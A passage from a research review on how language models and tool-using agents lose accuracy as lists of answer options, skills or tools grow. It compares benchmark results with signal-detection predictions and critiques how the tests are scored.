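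Of the two versions of the dilution account, this evidence favors the one in which close competitors cause the harm. Neutral filler has little effect on most recent models, but a single well-chosen distractor can make them perform much worse. Almost all the text in a long list of tools resembles what the agent is looking for, so it belongs with the distractors.

### Finding a passage and comparing options

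Even so, in none of these experiments did a model have to choose among competing options. In Chroma's test, a sentence either gives the college classmate's advice or doesn't, and a model that has found the right one needs no other. The extra facts in an arithmetic problem aren't options to choose from. Liu and colleagues' prompts, with one correct document among 10 to 30, most resemble a set of options, but the model had to answer a question rather than choose a document, and it could often answer from memory.

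An agent with 58 tools may find several that would partly do the job, and must then compare their descriptions to choose the best one. Finding a passage only requires matching one piece of text to one question, so a model could do that flawlessly and still choose tools badly. In Anthropic's example of notification-send-user and notification-send-channel, a model might find both tools immediately, wherever they were in the list, and then send a private message to the whole channel.

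## Experiments in which a model picks one answer from a growing list

Multiple-choice tests do make a model choose among competing options, but until recently most of them offered only four or five.

### Ten options and favorite letters

For several years the standard test for language models was MMLU, which has questions in 57 subjects with four options each. By 2024 the best models scored close to 90%, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, raised the number of options to ten. Scores dropped by 16 to 33 points, with GPT-4o falling from 88.7% to 72.6%. But the team had also removed questions that most of eight small models could answer and added harder science problems, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the six extra options. The best models now score well even with ten options. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*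 (2026) lists a score of 91.6% for Claude Opus 5.

A simpler problem was that some models chose certain letters too often. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. When the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, Llama 30B answered A 35% of the time and D only 16%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its exam score from 53% to 68%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41%.

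A model that often answers A may favor either the letter itself or the first option listed. To find out which, the researchers shuffled the letters so that A could label an option anywhere in the list. GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, most of the bias disappeared, so GPT-3.5-Turbo mainly favored letters. Several other models still favored certain positions without the letters.

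Strong models now show little of either bias on short lists. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Ok, Park and Lee (2026) gave 41 open models 12 tests, rotating each question's options through every position. The more accurate a model was on a test, the less often its answer changed with the order (a rank correlation of −0.95). On questions from the American law school admission test, shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). Neither group became less accurate overall. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a video test, found that position bias had shrunk in frontier models but not disappeared.

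So the order of the options matters mostly when a model is uncertain of the answer. Its effect is worth checking again on long lists, where there are more sources of uncertainty.

### Lists of 5 to 640

Lin and colleagues tested models on six tasks: finding a useful passage among web search results, finding one for a HotpotQA question (which draws on several documents), diagnosing a hospital patient, classifying a scientific paper, putting a product in a category, and answering exam questions. The lists had 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160 options. Accuracy fell as the lists grew in every task and in all four families of open models (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi). For diagnosis, the team extended the lists to 640 options and also tested GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI.

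The hit rate was bound to fall somewhat, because even a chooser whose judgment never gets worse will make more mistakes on a longer list. The table therefore compares the results with a prediction from the signal-detection formula. The last column shows what each model's hit rate on the long list would be if its d′ (the correct option's average lead over a distractor) stayed the same as with 5 options.

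| Task | Model | 5 options | Long list | Expected at the same d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% (160 options) | 90% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 62.2% (160 options) | 65% |
| HotpotQA | Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% (160 options) | 43% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 77.5% (160 options) | 83% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 49.0% (640 options) | 72% |
| Diagnosis | Phi-4-mini | 85.0% | 9.0% (160 options) | 37% |

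Llama's fall of 33 points is almost exactly what the formula predicts for a chooser whose judgment hasn't changed. The same is true of Qwen3-30B. Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the three, did much worse than its results with 5 options would suggest, so long lists do seem to have impaired it. The HotpotQA figures come from 1,000 questions, so a gap of 14 points is far too large to be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 is harder to judge. It made only three mistakes in 200 diagnoses with 5 options, so its starting d′ is uncertain, and the gap between its 77.5% with 160 options and the expected 83% is weak evidence. Its drop between 160 and 640 options is stronger evidence. A chooser with constant d′ that scores 77.5% with 160 options should score about 64% with 640, but GPT-5.4 scored 49.0%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B scored about 9% with 640 options, Llama 2% and Phi 0%.

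The formula is a rough guide, mainly because it treats every question as equally hard. If a test mixes very easy questions with very hard ones, accuracy falls more slowly than the formula predicts, because the model still gets the easy ones right when the list is long and was already missing many of the hard ones. A model whose accuracy only matches the prediction may therefore have become slightly worse at choosing as the list grew.

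A still simpler baseline assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) uses it to fit the scores of four models on lists of up to 10 choices. If a model knows a share a of the answers, its accuracy with k choices is a + (1 − a)/k. Llama scored 95.3% with 5 options, so by this rule it should still score 94% with 160, far above its actual score. Models evidently have partial knowledge, which is enough to pick the right answer from 5 options but often not from 160.

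### More text or more competitors

Prompt length alone does not seem to explain the drop in accuracy. A prompt with 160 diagnoses ran to about 18,600 tokens, but accuracy also fell with 160 categories for scientific papers, which took up only 1,400 tokens.

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by adding filler. With 7,520 tokens of filler, accuracy on HotpotQA rose by 2.5 points for Phi and 1.5 for Llama, and didn't change for Qwen. Accuracy on diagnosis fell by 5 points for Phi, 8.5 for Llama and 3 for Qwen. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But all three models did worse on diagnosis at every length of filler, so length probably has a small real effect on that task.

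The filler was labelled as irrelevant to the question, which made this an easy test. Shi and colleagues had found that telling a model to ignore irrelevant text helps it do so, so unlabelled filler might do more harm. The team's other control, which used wordier distractors, doesn't have this weakness, and it did not consistently lower Llama's accuracy further. The number of competing answers therefore seems to matter much more than the amount of text.

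Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, reached the same view with a different task. Their models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of up to 100. There were only 30 such sentences, but each appeared in 1,000 lists of each size, with different distractors in a different order. The distractors were simple sentences in an easy version, while the full version included some long ones that correctly used constructions people often get wrong.

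Gemini 3 Pro found the error in 99% of the easy lists of 100 and 86% of the full ones. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model, found it in 71% and 14%. Both versions had 100 options, so the difference must come from the distractors. Various kinds of filler made much less difference to the better models, except for HyperCLOVA X Think, another Korean model. Its accuracy on easy lists of 100 varied by 47 points with the type and position of the filler, and English text lowered it most.

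### The shrinking lead of the correct option

The model picks the option with the highest score, so Lin and colleagues also tracked the correct option's lead, which is its score minus the best distractor's. On HotpotQA, the average lead, adjusted for answer length, fell from 1.97 with 5 options to 0.80 with 160 in Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 in Llama, and from 0.75 to −0.45 in Phi. A negative lead means that some distractor outscored the correct option.

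They attribute this to the model losing confidence in the correct option, because that option's score fell steeply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly level. The measurement is sound, but it doesn't establish their explanation, for two reasons.

As a list grows, the correct option's lead over the best distractor shrinks even for an unimpaired chooser. The best of 159 distractors will nearly always score higher than the best of 4, though no single distractor has become more attractive. In the signal-detection formula with d′ fixed at 3, the correct option leads the best distractor by about 2.0 on average with 5 options and by 0.3 with 160. With d′ fixed at 2, the average lead is negative by 160 options.

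The scores are also logarithms of probabilities, which have to add up to 1. When 155 new distractors each take a little probability, the correct option's score falls, even if it remains just as probable relative to each of the original distractors. The same effect lowers the best distractor's score, but being the best of a larger set raises it. These two effects can roughly cancel, so the best distractor's score would stay about the same while the correct option's score fell sharply.

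To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to compare the correct option with one fixed rival as other options are added to the list. Two teams have done this with decision models, which return a probability for every option instead of writing text. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested a small decision model called Laya on lists of 2 to 35 options, where each longer list contained all the shorter ones. Although accuracy fell, the odds of the correct option against a given rival rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 7.9 every time the number of options doubled.

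Laya's accuracy fell because a longer list contains more distractors. Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the correct option with each distractor alone. Combining these two-way answers predicted its accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 points. Most of the distractors Laya chose from the full list are probably ones it would also have chosen in a two-way comparison.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, gave a commercial decision model called Jev a customer's message with just two labels, the right one and its strongest rival, and then added weaker rivals. Accuracy was 85.3% with two labels and 85.9% with 64 labels from the same set. Adding unrelated labels, such as names of emotions, to bring the total to 255 lowered accuracy to 81.4%, about four points below the two-label result.

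Unrelated labels did more harm than related ones, which doesn't fit the idea that only close competitors matter. The right label and its rival also stayed in the first two places, where any preference for early options would have protected them. Jev and Laya are specialized models, and general language models may behave differently. When Rajput and colleagues put the same lists in a prompt for a small Qwen model, a single extra option changed the odds far more than it did in Jev.

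### The hold of early options

Lin and colleagues' other pattern, a preference for options early in the list, is harder to explain away. They spread the correct diagnoses evenly, so each fifth of the list held a fifth of them. With 160 options, Llama made 81% of its picks from the first fifth, Phi 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. The three models made 1%, 3% and 9% of their picks, respectively, from the last fifth.

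These shares limit how accurate a model can be, however well it reads the options. Llama made only 13% of its picks from the second fifth of the list and 6% from the other three fifths together, so correct picks from beyond the first fifth could make up at most 19% of its total. Adding the most it could get right in the first fifth, 20%, gives a ceiling of 39%. The same calculation gives ceilings of 49% for Phi and 76% for Qwen. The signal-detection formula does not include this limit, which may explain a good part of the loss beyond what the formula predicts.

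The models preferred early positions rather than low numbers, unlike GPT-3.5-Turbo, which preferred certain letters. When the team numbered the list backward, so that the first option had the highest number, the models still picked from the front. Something similar may now be true of short lists. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letters in legal questions with four options.

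To test how an early option continues to influence the choice, the researchers gave Llama HotpotQA lists of 80 options without the correct one and noted which distractor scored highest. They then inserted the correct option at different positions. Llama usually picked it when it was near the front. The later it appeared, the less probability Llama gave it and the more often Llama still picked the original top distractor. The distractors were the same each time, so only position can explain the difference. Stronger models sometimes recovered slightly when the correct option was at the very end, which fits the advantage that position encoding gives to the most recent text.

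A person reading down a list might settle on a favorite and give later entries less thought. The experiment is consistent with a model doing something similar, but it doesn't show that, because causal masking also favors early text regardless of its content.

Lee and Son's results suggest that models choose from the front of the list partly because they can't tell the options apart. In full lists of 100 sentences, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten about 63% of the time and EXAONE about 41%, although the error was there in only 10% of lists. In easy lists of the same size, the figures were about 19% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro stayed close to 10% in both. So a long list isn't enough to make a model favor the front; the options also have to be hard for that model to distinguish.

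The models' attention did not predict which part of the list they would pick from. On HotpotQA with 80 options, Llama spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi attended most to the later options, but both picked from the front. Lin and colleagues found similar mismatches in other tasks and at other list lengths.

Attention weights show where a model gathers information, but not how it uses that information. A head that attends to an option can lower its chance of being chosen, just as Qu and Gomes found heads that made a wrong plan less likely. An average over many heads doesn't separate these from heads that favor the option. Later tokens also contain information from earlier ones, so a model attending to the last options may get a good deal of information about the first. Dilution could still occur inside particular heads, which an average over the model wouldn't reveal.

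### Other long lists

Sorting requests to a virtual assistant is closer to an agent's daily work. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, asked models to pick the purpose of each of 600 such requests from a list of 5, 20, 50 or 150. The table compares some of their results, and those of Lee and Son on full lists, with the same prediction as before.

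| Task | Model | Short list | Long list | Expected at the same d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, 5 or 150 options | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 94.2% | 93% |
| Requests, 5 or 150 options | Qwen3.6-27B | 99.5% | 91.2% | 93% |
| Requests, 5 or 150 options | Mistral-Small-24B | 98.8% | 78.2% | 86% |
| Korean errors, 4 or 100 options | Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 87% |
| Korean errors, 4 or 100 options | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 76% |
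| Korean errors, 4 or 100 options | HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 56% |
| Korean errors, 4 or 100 options | A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 46% |
| Korean errors, 4 or 100 options | EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31% |

The better models again scored within a few points of the prediction, and some of the weaker ones scored well below it. A.X-4.0 did better than predicted, probably because the 30 errors varied a lot in difficulty and it kept finding the easy ones.

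Khan and colleagues describe the decline with their own law. When they plotted the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer against the logarithm of N − 1, Laya's results fell on a straight line with a slope of between 0.68 and 0.88. A slope of 1 would mean every added option competes equally. After fitting the line to lists of up to 6 options, they predicted accuracy on lists of 7 to 12 to within 0.6 points. The HotpotQA results in the earlier table give similar slopes of 0.68 for Llama, 0.71 for Qwen3-30B and 0.79 for Phi. The signal-detection formula gives a slope of roughly 0.63 to 0.73 over the same range.

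Using the law to extrapolate from a short list can be inaccurate. Its predictions were off by 5 to 11 points on a list of 35 labels that mixed five different subjects. How fast accuracy falls depends on what the new options are, not just how many there are.

The way a model gives its answer can produce what looks like overload. With 50 purposes to choose from, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% when Rafe and Das read its pick from the probabilities of the option labels, but 41.5% when they asked it to write out a probability for every option. The list and the requests were the same, so the low score reflects the writing task more than the choice. Laya's score fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50 because its software allows a fixed number of tokens for the options. With 50 options, it cut off every description and left only the names.

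On shorter lists, strong and weak models lose accuracy in different patterns. *CLEAR* (2026) began with medical questions that had one correct answer and one distractor, then restored the other distractors one at a time. GPT-5.2 and other strong models lost about the same amount of accuracy with each added distractor. Weaker models lost the most with the first and less with each one after that. The signal-detection formula predicts both patterns without assuming any overload. As the list grows from 2 options to 5, predicted accuracy falls by a little over 1 point per added option at a d′ of 3, and by 13, 8 and then 6 points at a d′ of 1.

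Extra options do the least harm when the model can work out the answer without them. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared 5 options with 11. On school arithmetic, GPT-4o and the Llama models did about as well with either number, presumably because they calculated the answer first and then looked for it in the list. On simple reasoning about short stories, the number of options significantly affected the accuracy of every model's final pick.

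Options written for a different question can still lower accuracy. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) put the options of several questions into one shared list, and every model lost accuracy on every test. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 51% to 41% on MMMU-Pro, a hard test with images. But the models also had to answer several questions from the same list, so the task changed as well as the number of options.

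Part of the loss on long lists may come from too little training on them. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options and tested them on each number. The models did best when tested on the number of options they were trained on, and training on too few options was worse than training on too many. Most exam questions have four or five options, so a model has probably seen very few multiple-choice questions with anywhere near 160. If this explains much of the loss, training on longer lists should reduce it.

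### When every new option is wrong

Every option added in these tests counts as wrong, so no model or person could be expected to have a higher hit rate on a longer list. The hit rate also treats all mistakes alike. A model that confuses two kinds of pneumonia gets the same score as one that diagnoses a broken wrist. A list of 5 options may include only one lung disease, while a list of 640 may include a dozen, so mistakes on long lists could well be closer to the truth than mistakes on short ones. The value of the choice might then fall much more slowly than the hit rate as the list grows.

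Some options marked wrong may be right. Patients in intensive care often have several illnesses at once, so a longer list of diagnoses is more likely to include another that applies. Lin and colleagues don't explain how they chose the distractors or whether a doctor checked them, so errors in the answer key could explain some of GPT-5.4's fall to 49.0%.

Answer keys can mark correct options as wrong even when a question has only ten options. When Wang and colleagues expanded the old exam, they had a model flag options that might be correct, and experts then reviewed them. In the roughly 8,000 questions from MMLU, the experts found 1,953 correct options that the key marked as wrong. These were removed before testing any models. Lee and Son also screened their distractors, using a sentence only if it passed three spell checkers. Their strongest model still lost 13 points between 4 options and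 100, so faulty answer keys can't fully explain losses on long lists.

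## Experiments on agents with growing sets of tools and skills

Agents choose most often among tools and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions for one kind of job, such as summarizing a report, and the agent picks it by reading a short description. Some tests give the model a list of tools or skills to pick from, as in a multiple-choice question. In others, the agent has a job to finish and can try another tool if the first fails.

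### A library of 200 skills

In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) asked whether one agent with a library of skills could replace a team of agents that message each other. A single agent with three or four skills could, and it used about half as many tokens. Li then tested how often GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill as the library grew from 5 skills to 200. Each prompt contained a task and a list of skills with one-line descriptions, and the model had to name one skill.

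Both models stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to about 20% with 200. Li fitted the results with the curve

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

where α is the accuracy with few skills (about 97%), κ is the number of skills at which accuracy has halved, and γ controls how steeply it falls. The half-accuracy point κ was 92 for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o, and γ was 1.72 and 1.56.

Li calls the decline a "phase transition", a term from physics for a sudden change at a particular point, as when water freezes. The fitted curve is smooth, with no such point. Each added skill does the most harm when there are about 40 skills for GPT-4o-mini and about 30 for GPT-4o, and the decline is already slowing by the time N reaches κ. *SkillCoach* (2026) similarly defines a "degradation boundary" as the first library size at which a selection score has dropped by at least 0.10 and doesn't recover.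 This boundary may be a useful warning, but any steady decline will cross it somewhere, so crossing it isn't evidence of a threshold.

The decline is still much steeper than in most of the multiple-choice tests, perhaps because of how Li built the library. The full library has 200 skills, five in each of 40 categories, and the smaller libraries in this test are random draws from it. A skill in a library of 20 has on average 0.4 others from its own category alongside it, compared with four in the full library. The table compares Li's two curves with the average accuracy of a chooser that always finds the right category and then guesses among the skills in it.

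| Skills (N) | GPT-4o-mini, fitted curve | GPT-4o, fitted curve | Right category, then a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 72% | 67% | 61% |
| 100 | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The match suggests that both models usually chose the right category and had trouble only in choosing a skill within it. That would also explain why GPT-4o did no better than the weaker model, which surprised Li. If a request doesn't make clear which of five similar skills it needs, a stronger model has no better basis for choosing. But Li meant each request to fit only one skill, so this explanation is an inference from the numbers.

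In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the right tool 98% of the time from 10 tools, 92% from 50 and 88% from 100, whereas Li's curve puts the same model at 45% with 100 skills. A fixed limit on how many options the model can handle couldn't produce both results. The signal-detection formula, applied to the *HumanMCP* score with 10 tools, predicts 91% with 100. The actual 88% is close to that, so the test shows little sign that longer lists impaired the model's judgment.

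### Similar skills, long instructions and human limits

Li also tested the effect of similarity directly. With 20 skills that all did different things, both models chose correctly every time. When the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. Accuracy was lower still with ten groups of three similar skills. GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing within a group.

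The two libraries of 20 were the same length, so similarity must have caused the difference between them. But it isn't clear that the models were making real mistakes. Li describes the look-alikes as skills that do something else, such as computing an average when the task calls for a sum, but the published examples are synonyms. "Calculate Sum" competes with "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and "Write Email" with "Compose Email". An agent that picked "Compute Total" would be marked wrong even though it would get the right total. If those examples are typical, much of the loss in accuracy shows only that a model can't guess which of several equivalent skills the experimenter had in mind.

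Li expected longer instructions to make the choice harder. To test this, Li included each skill's full instructions in the prompt, at about 30, 100 or 300 tokens per skill. With 150 skills, the instructions totalled roughly 4,500 tokens at the shortest length and 45,000 at the longest. Accuracy was about the same at all three lengths for both models. Li concedes that the long instructions may have been too generic to make the choice harder, but the result agrees with what Lin and colleagues found when they made their distractors wordier.

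Li compares the decline with limits on human thinking, but most of the comparisons don't fit what the experiments measured. Hick's law concerns speed, while Li measured accuracy. The limit of about seven items applies to what people can remember once a list is gone. A model still has the whole list in its context when it answers, and its accuracy in these experiments halved at more than 80 skills. Long instructions did no harm, although Li had expected them to because of cognitive load theory, which holds that people do worse when a task demands more than their working memory can hold.

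Models do resemble people in confusing similar things more often than dissimilar ones. But any chooser that makes mistakes would do that, so it isn't evidence that models share a human limit. Li also borrows a remedy from research on people, which is to pick a category before picking a skill.

### Catalogs of up to 741 tools

An agent calling a tool can go wrong in more ways than one picking from a list, because it also has to fill in the tool's inputs. In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and added other tools at random until the definitions filled between 8,192 and 120,000 tokens. The shortest catalogs had about 49 tools and the longest about 741. A call counted as correct if the tool's name and inputs matched the answer key.

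The table gives each model's best and worst score on two sets of requests, across all the catalog sizes and positions of the right tool that the team tried.

| Model | Easier requests, best | Easier requests, worst | Harder requests, best | Harder requests, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 76% | 82% | 60% |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | 45% | 79% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 22% | 73% | 7% |
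| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 9% | 64% | 6% |
| Mistral Large | 94% | 0% | 78% | 0% |

Comparing the best result with the worst exaggerates the effect of catalog size, since chance and the position of the right tool also affect the results. But those factors can't plausibly account for a drop from 93% to 22%. GPT-4o did far better than the open models on the same catalogs, so the number of tools a model can handle depends heavily on the model.

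Some of the worst scores reflect trouble writing a call rather than choosing a tool. At 120,000 tokens, Mistral Large wrote long, rambling replies and made up function names. A tool's position in the list also mattered more in the longest catalogs. Llama 3.1 70B and two smaller models did better when the right tool came late, whereas Lin and colleagues found that models favored early options.

Adding a few similar tools can also lower accuracy. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) took 200 requests with an average of 2.7 tools each and used language models to write about three more similar tools per request. All nine models tested made fewer correct calls with the larger sets, by between 1% and 8%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 91.5% to 89.0%. Claude's drop amounts to only five requests,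 so the result for any one model could be chance, but all nine did worse.

With the larger tool sets, 23% to 56% of failures came from calling the wrong tool, depending on the model. Many of the others came from giving the right tool the wrong inputs, so similar tools may make it harder for a model to use the right tool correctly, as well as to choose it.

More recent models can also struggle with a short list. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on shortlists made by a search step. With five tools on the shortlist, the model picked the right one 87% of the time. When the right tool was on the list but the search step had ranked another one first, its accuracy fell to 61%. Five options are hardly too many to read, so the trouble must lie in how similar they are or how the requests are worded. One catalog in the study has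 separate tools called calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area, and more than one of them could probably be right for the same request.

### Scoring the pick and scoring the task

All these tests compare the agent's chosen tool, or its complete call, with an answer key. This makes it easy to see where an agent went wrong, but it also counts a tool as wrong even if it would have answered the request. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor give the example of an agent that was asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking and called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of the one that looks up a single team. This counts as an error, although the table includes the team's ranking.

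Answer keys can also reject valid tool inputs. When Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor reworded the requests without changing the tools, scores fell by 8% to 19%, but 70% to 90% of the errors came from inputs that didn't match the key. For one weather request, the key accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL", but not "Miami, FL". Most of the drop therefore came from the scoring.

Accuracy in picking a tool can also change by a different amount than accuracy on the complete call, which includes the tool's inputs. In *JTPRO* (2026), GPT-5 picked the expected tool 73% of the time from a catalog of 500 and 68% of the time from a catalog of 1,000, but the share of its calls that were right in every detail fell only from 63% to 62%. Perhaps it would have got the inputs wrong anyway on most of the requests where the larger catalog led it to pick the wrong tool.

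The alternative is to let the agent use its tools and check whether it finishes the task. The agent can then recover from a bad first choice, or succeed with a tool that the designers never thought of. The share of tasks finished therefore comes closer to measuring the value of the agent's choice than a hit rate, which counts how often it picks the expected tool. But an agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its choice of tools, such as misreading a result or running out of time.

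### When extra tools open a new route

*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on the results of 250 tasks, such as looking up flights or editing files. The agents used real services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to models. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. A language model compared written answers with the correct ones, and a program checked the files for tasks that changed them.

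Each agent first had only the servers that a task was known to need, then about 220 tools, enough for every task in the test, and finally about 550. The definitions for the full set took up about 140,000 tokens, too many for most of the models.

| Model | Minimal set | About 220 tools | About 550 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
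| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.4% | 49.9% | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7% | 18.9% | – |

Claude did as well with 220 tools as with only the few it needed, and Qwen3-235B-2507 scored 8 points higher with 220 than with the minimal set. In one task, Claude had to get information from a dataset through a tool that required a true-or-false input, but it entered text and was denied access. Claude gave up when it had only the minimal set. When it had 220 tools, it made the same mistake but then switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task. A test that scored Claude's choice of tool would have marked the web page tool as wrong.

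Lei and colleagues conclude that large tool sets give capable agents an advantage, but the evidence is thin. With 250 tasks, chance could occasionally produce a gain about as large as Qwen's 8 points and could easily produce GLM-4.5's 4 points. Claude's total didn't change. The losses with 550 tools are clearer, at 18 points for Claude and 22 for Qwen. None of the tasks was built around the 330 tools added last, so those tools added many distractors and probably few useful ways to solve the tasks. Claude also had little room left in its context for the tools' results, but Qwen had plenty and still lost more.

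The extra tools appear to have hurt GPT-5's performance most, with its score falling from 68.1% with the minimal set to 23.4% with 220 tools. But the interface through which the researchers used GPT-5 accepted at most 128 tools, so for the larger set they put the definitions in an ordinary prompt and had the model write its calls as text. They also tried this method on models that could take all 220 tools in the usual way. With 220 tools, switching to it lowered Claude's score from 62.4% to 15.1%, largely because Claude kept inventing the tools' outputs, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 52% to 41%.

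With the minimal set, GPT-5 did equally well whether it wrote its calls as text or made them in the usual way. But nobody tested it with 220 tools called in the usual way, and for several other models the text method became much worse when there were many tools. We therefore can't tell from the 45-point drop how much the extra tools hurt GPT-5. The same problem applies to GPT-4o and Kimi K2, which also have a 128-tool limit.

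There is better evidence that extra options help when they add abilities the agent lacked. *TimeART* (2026) describes a model trained to use 21 tools for analyzing measurements taken over time, including tools for forecasting and spotting anomalies. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% with 5 of the tools to 57.1% with all 21. The accuracy of Qwen3 8B, which had no training on the tools, fell from 43.5% to 40.3%. Additional tools seem to help a model more when it has been trained to use them.

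*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from skills that its agent could look up in a wiki-like library. As the library grew from nothing to about 200 skills, scores rose in every subject, including by 3 points in audio editing and 14 in spreadsheets. After that the gains nearly stopped, but the largest library did no harm. Similarly, in theory, someone choosing in a market of varied options gains less from each added option than from the one before.

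### Agents that pick nothing

Agents with many options sometimes use none of them. In *Skill-Use* (2026), agents had a library of 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, one of which was right for the task. They used the right skill less often with 10 skills than with 1, and the drop was larger for weaker models, but going from 10 to 30 made little further difference. When agents with larger libraries failed, they usually used no skill at all and rarely used a wrong one.

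This looks like deferral, although the agent still attempts the task without the skill. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) found something similar in a model trained to decide when a skill is worth using. Adding 50 unrelated skills to the original 18 lowered its success rate from 24.2% to 21.4%. The model never used an added skill in 263 skill calls, so if the drop is more than chance, mistakenly picking one can't explain it.

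An agent can also run out of space before it picks a tool. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and settings on made-up office tasks, with either 8 or 128 tools. The added tools were near-copies of the right ones for another workspace, region or collection, and the instructions included how to tell them apart. The larger set lowered the share of finished tasks by 17.5 percentage points, or by 12.3 points when the software hid the unneeded tools after the agent's first correct call.

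Most of that loss came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, which for some models included their reasoning. In the version that hid tools, 1.6% of runs hit the limit with 8 tools and 13.6% with 128, nearly always before the agent had called any tool. The grading program labeled 849 failures as errors in tool selection, but in all of them the agent hadn't called a tool.

Xu and colleagues then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six combinations that had hit it most often. The average loss these combinations showed with the larger set fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. For the eight combinations that never hit the original limit, results with 128 tools were within 3 points of those with 8. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was an exception. It lost 18.1 points even though it hardly ever hit the limit.

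Longer tool lists seem to make some models reason for longer. With enough room for that reasoning, most of the models in this test could still choose well. The extra tools then add expense and time but reduce accuracy only slightly.

### From 128 tools to more than a thousand

In other tests from 2026, agents also did modestly worse when they had far more tools than they needed. In *TRACER* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy in picking the right tool was 4.7 points lower with a full set of 128 tools than with a shortlist of 5, but on a banking test the model did at least 3.4 points better with the full set. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found that agents did better with only the tools from the servers they needed, especially when the context was long.

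*GatewayBench* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.1 with 158 to 358 irrelevant tools. Through one gateway, a program that connects an agent to many servers, the model finished 52% of tasks with 158 and 54% with 358. Through another gateway, its success rate fell from 36% to 23%, but each figure comes from a single run. The study did find losses in larger, simulated tool sets. It started at 158 irrelevant tools, so it couldn't show any harm done by the first hundred.

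*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with up to 1,168 tools. The model MiniMax-M3 finished 44% of 150 tasks with about 8 tools and 36% with all of them. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the researchers tried only one model with the full set because the tool definitions made every prompt 10 to 30 times longer. Still, a loss of 8 points is small for a set nearly 150 times as large.

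That test also leaves out most of the ways extra tools could help. To give every model the same conditions, the researchers replayed recorded results from an earlier successful run. An agent that tried a tool not used in that run normally got an error. Claude's workaround using the web-fetching tool in MCPVerse would probably have failed here, so the 8 points measure the harm from extra tools, with little chance for any benefit to offset it.

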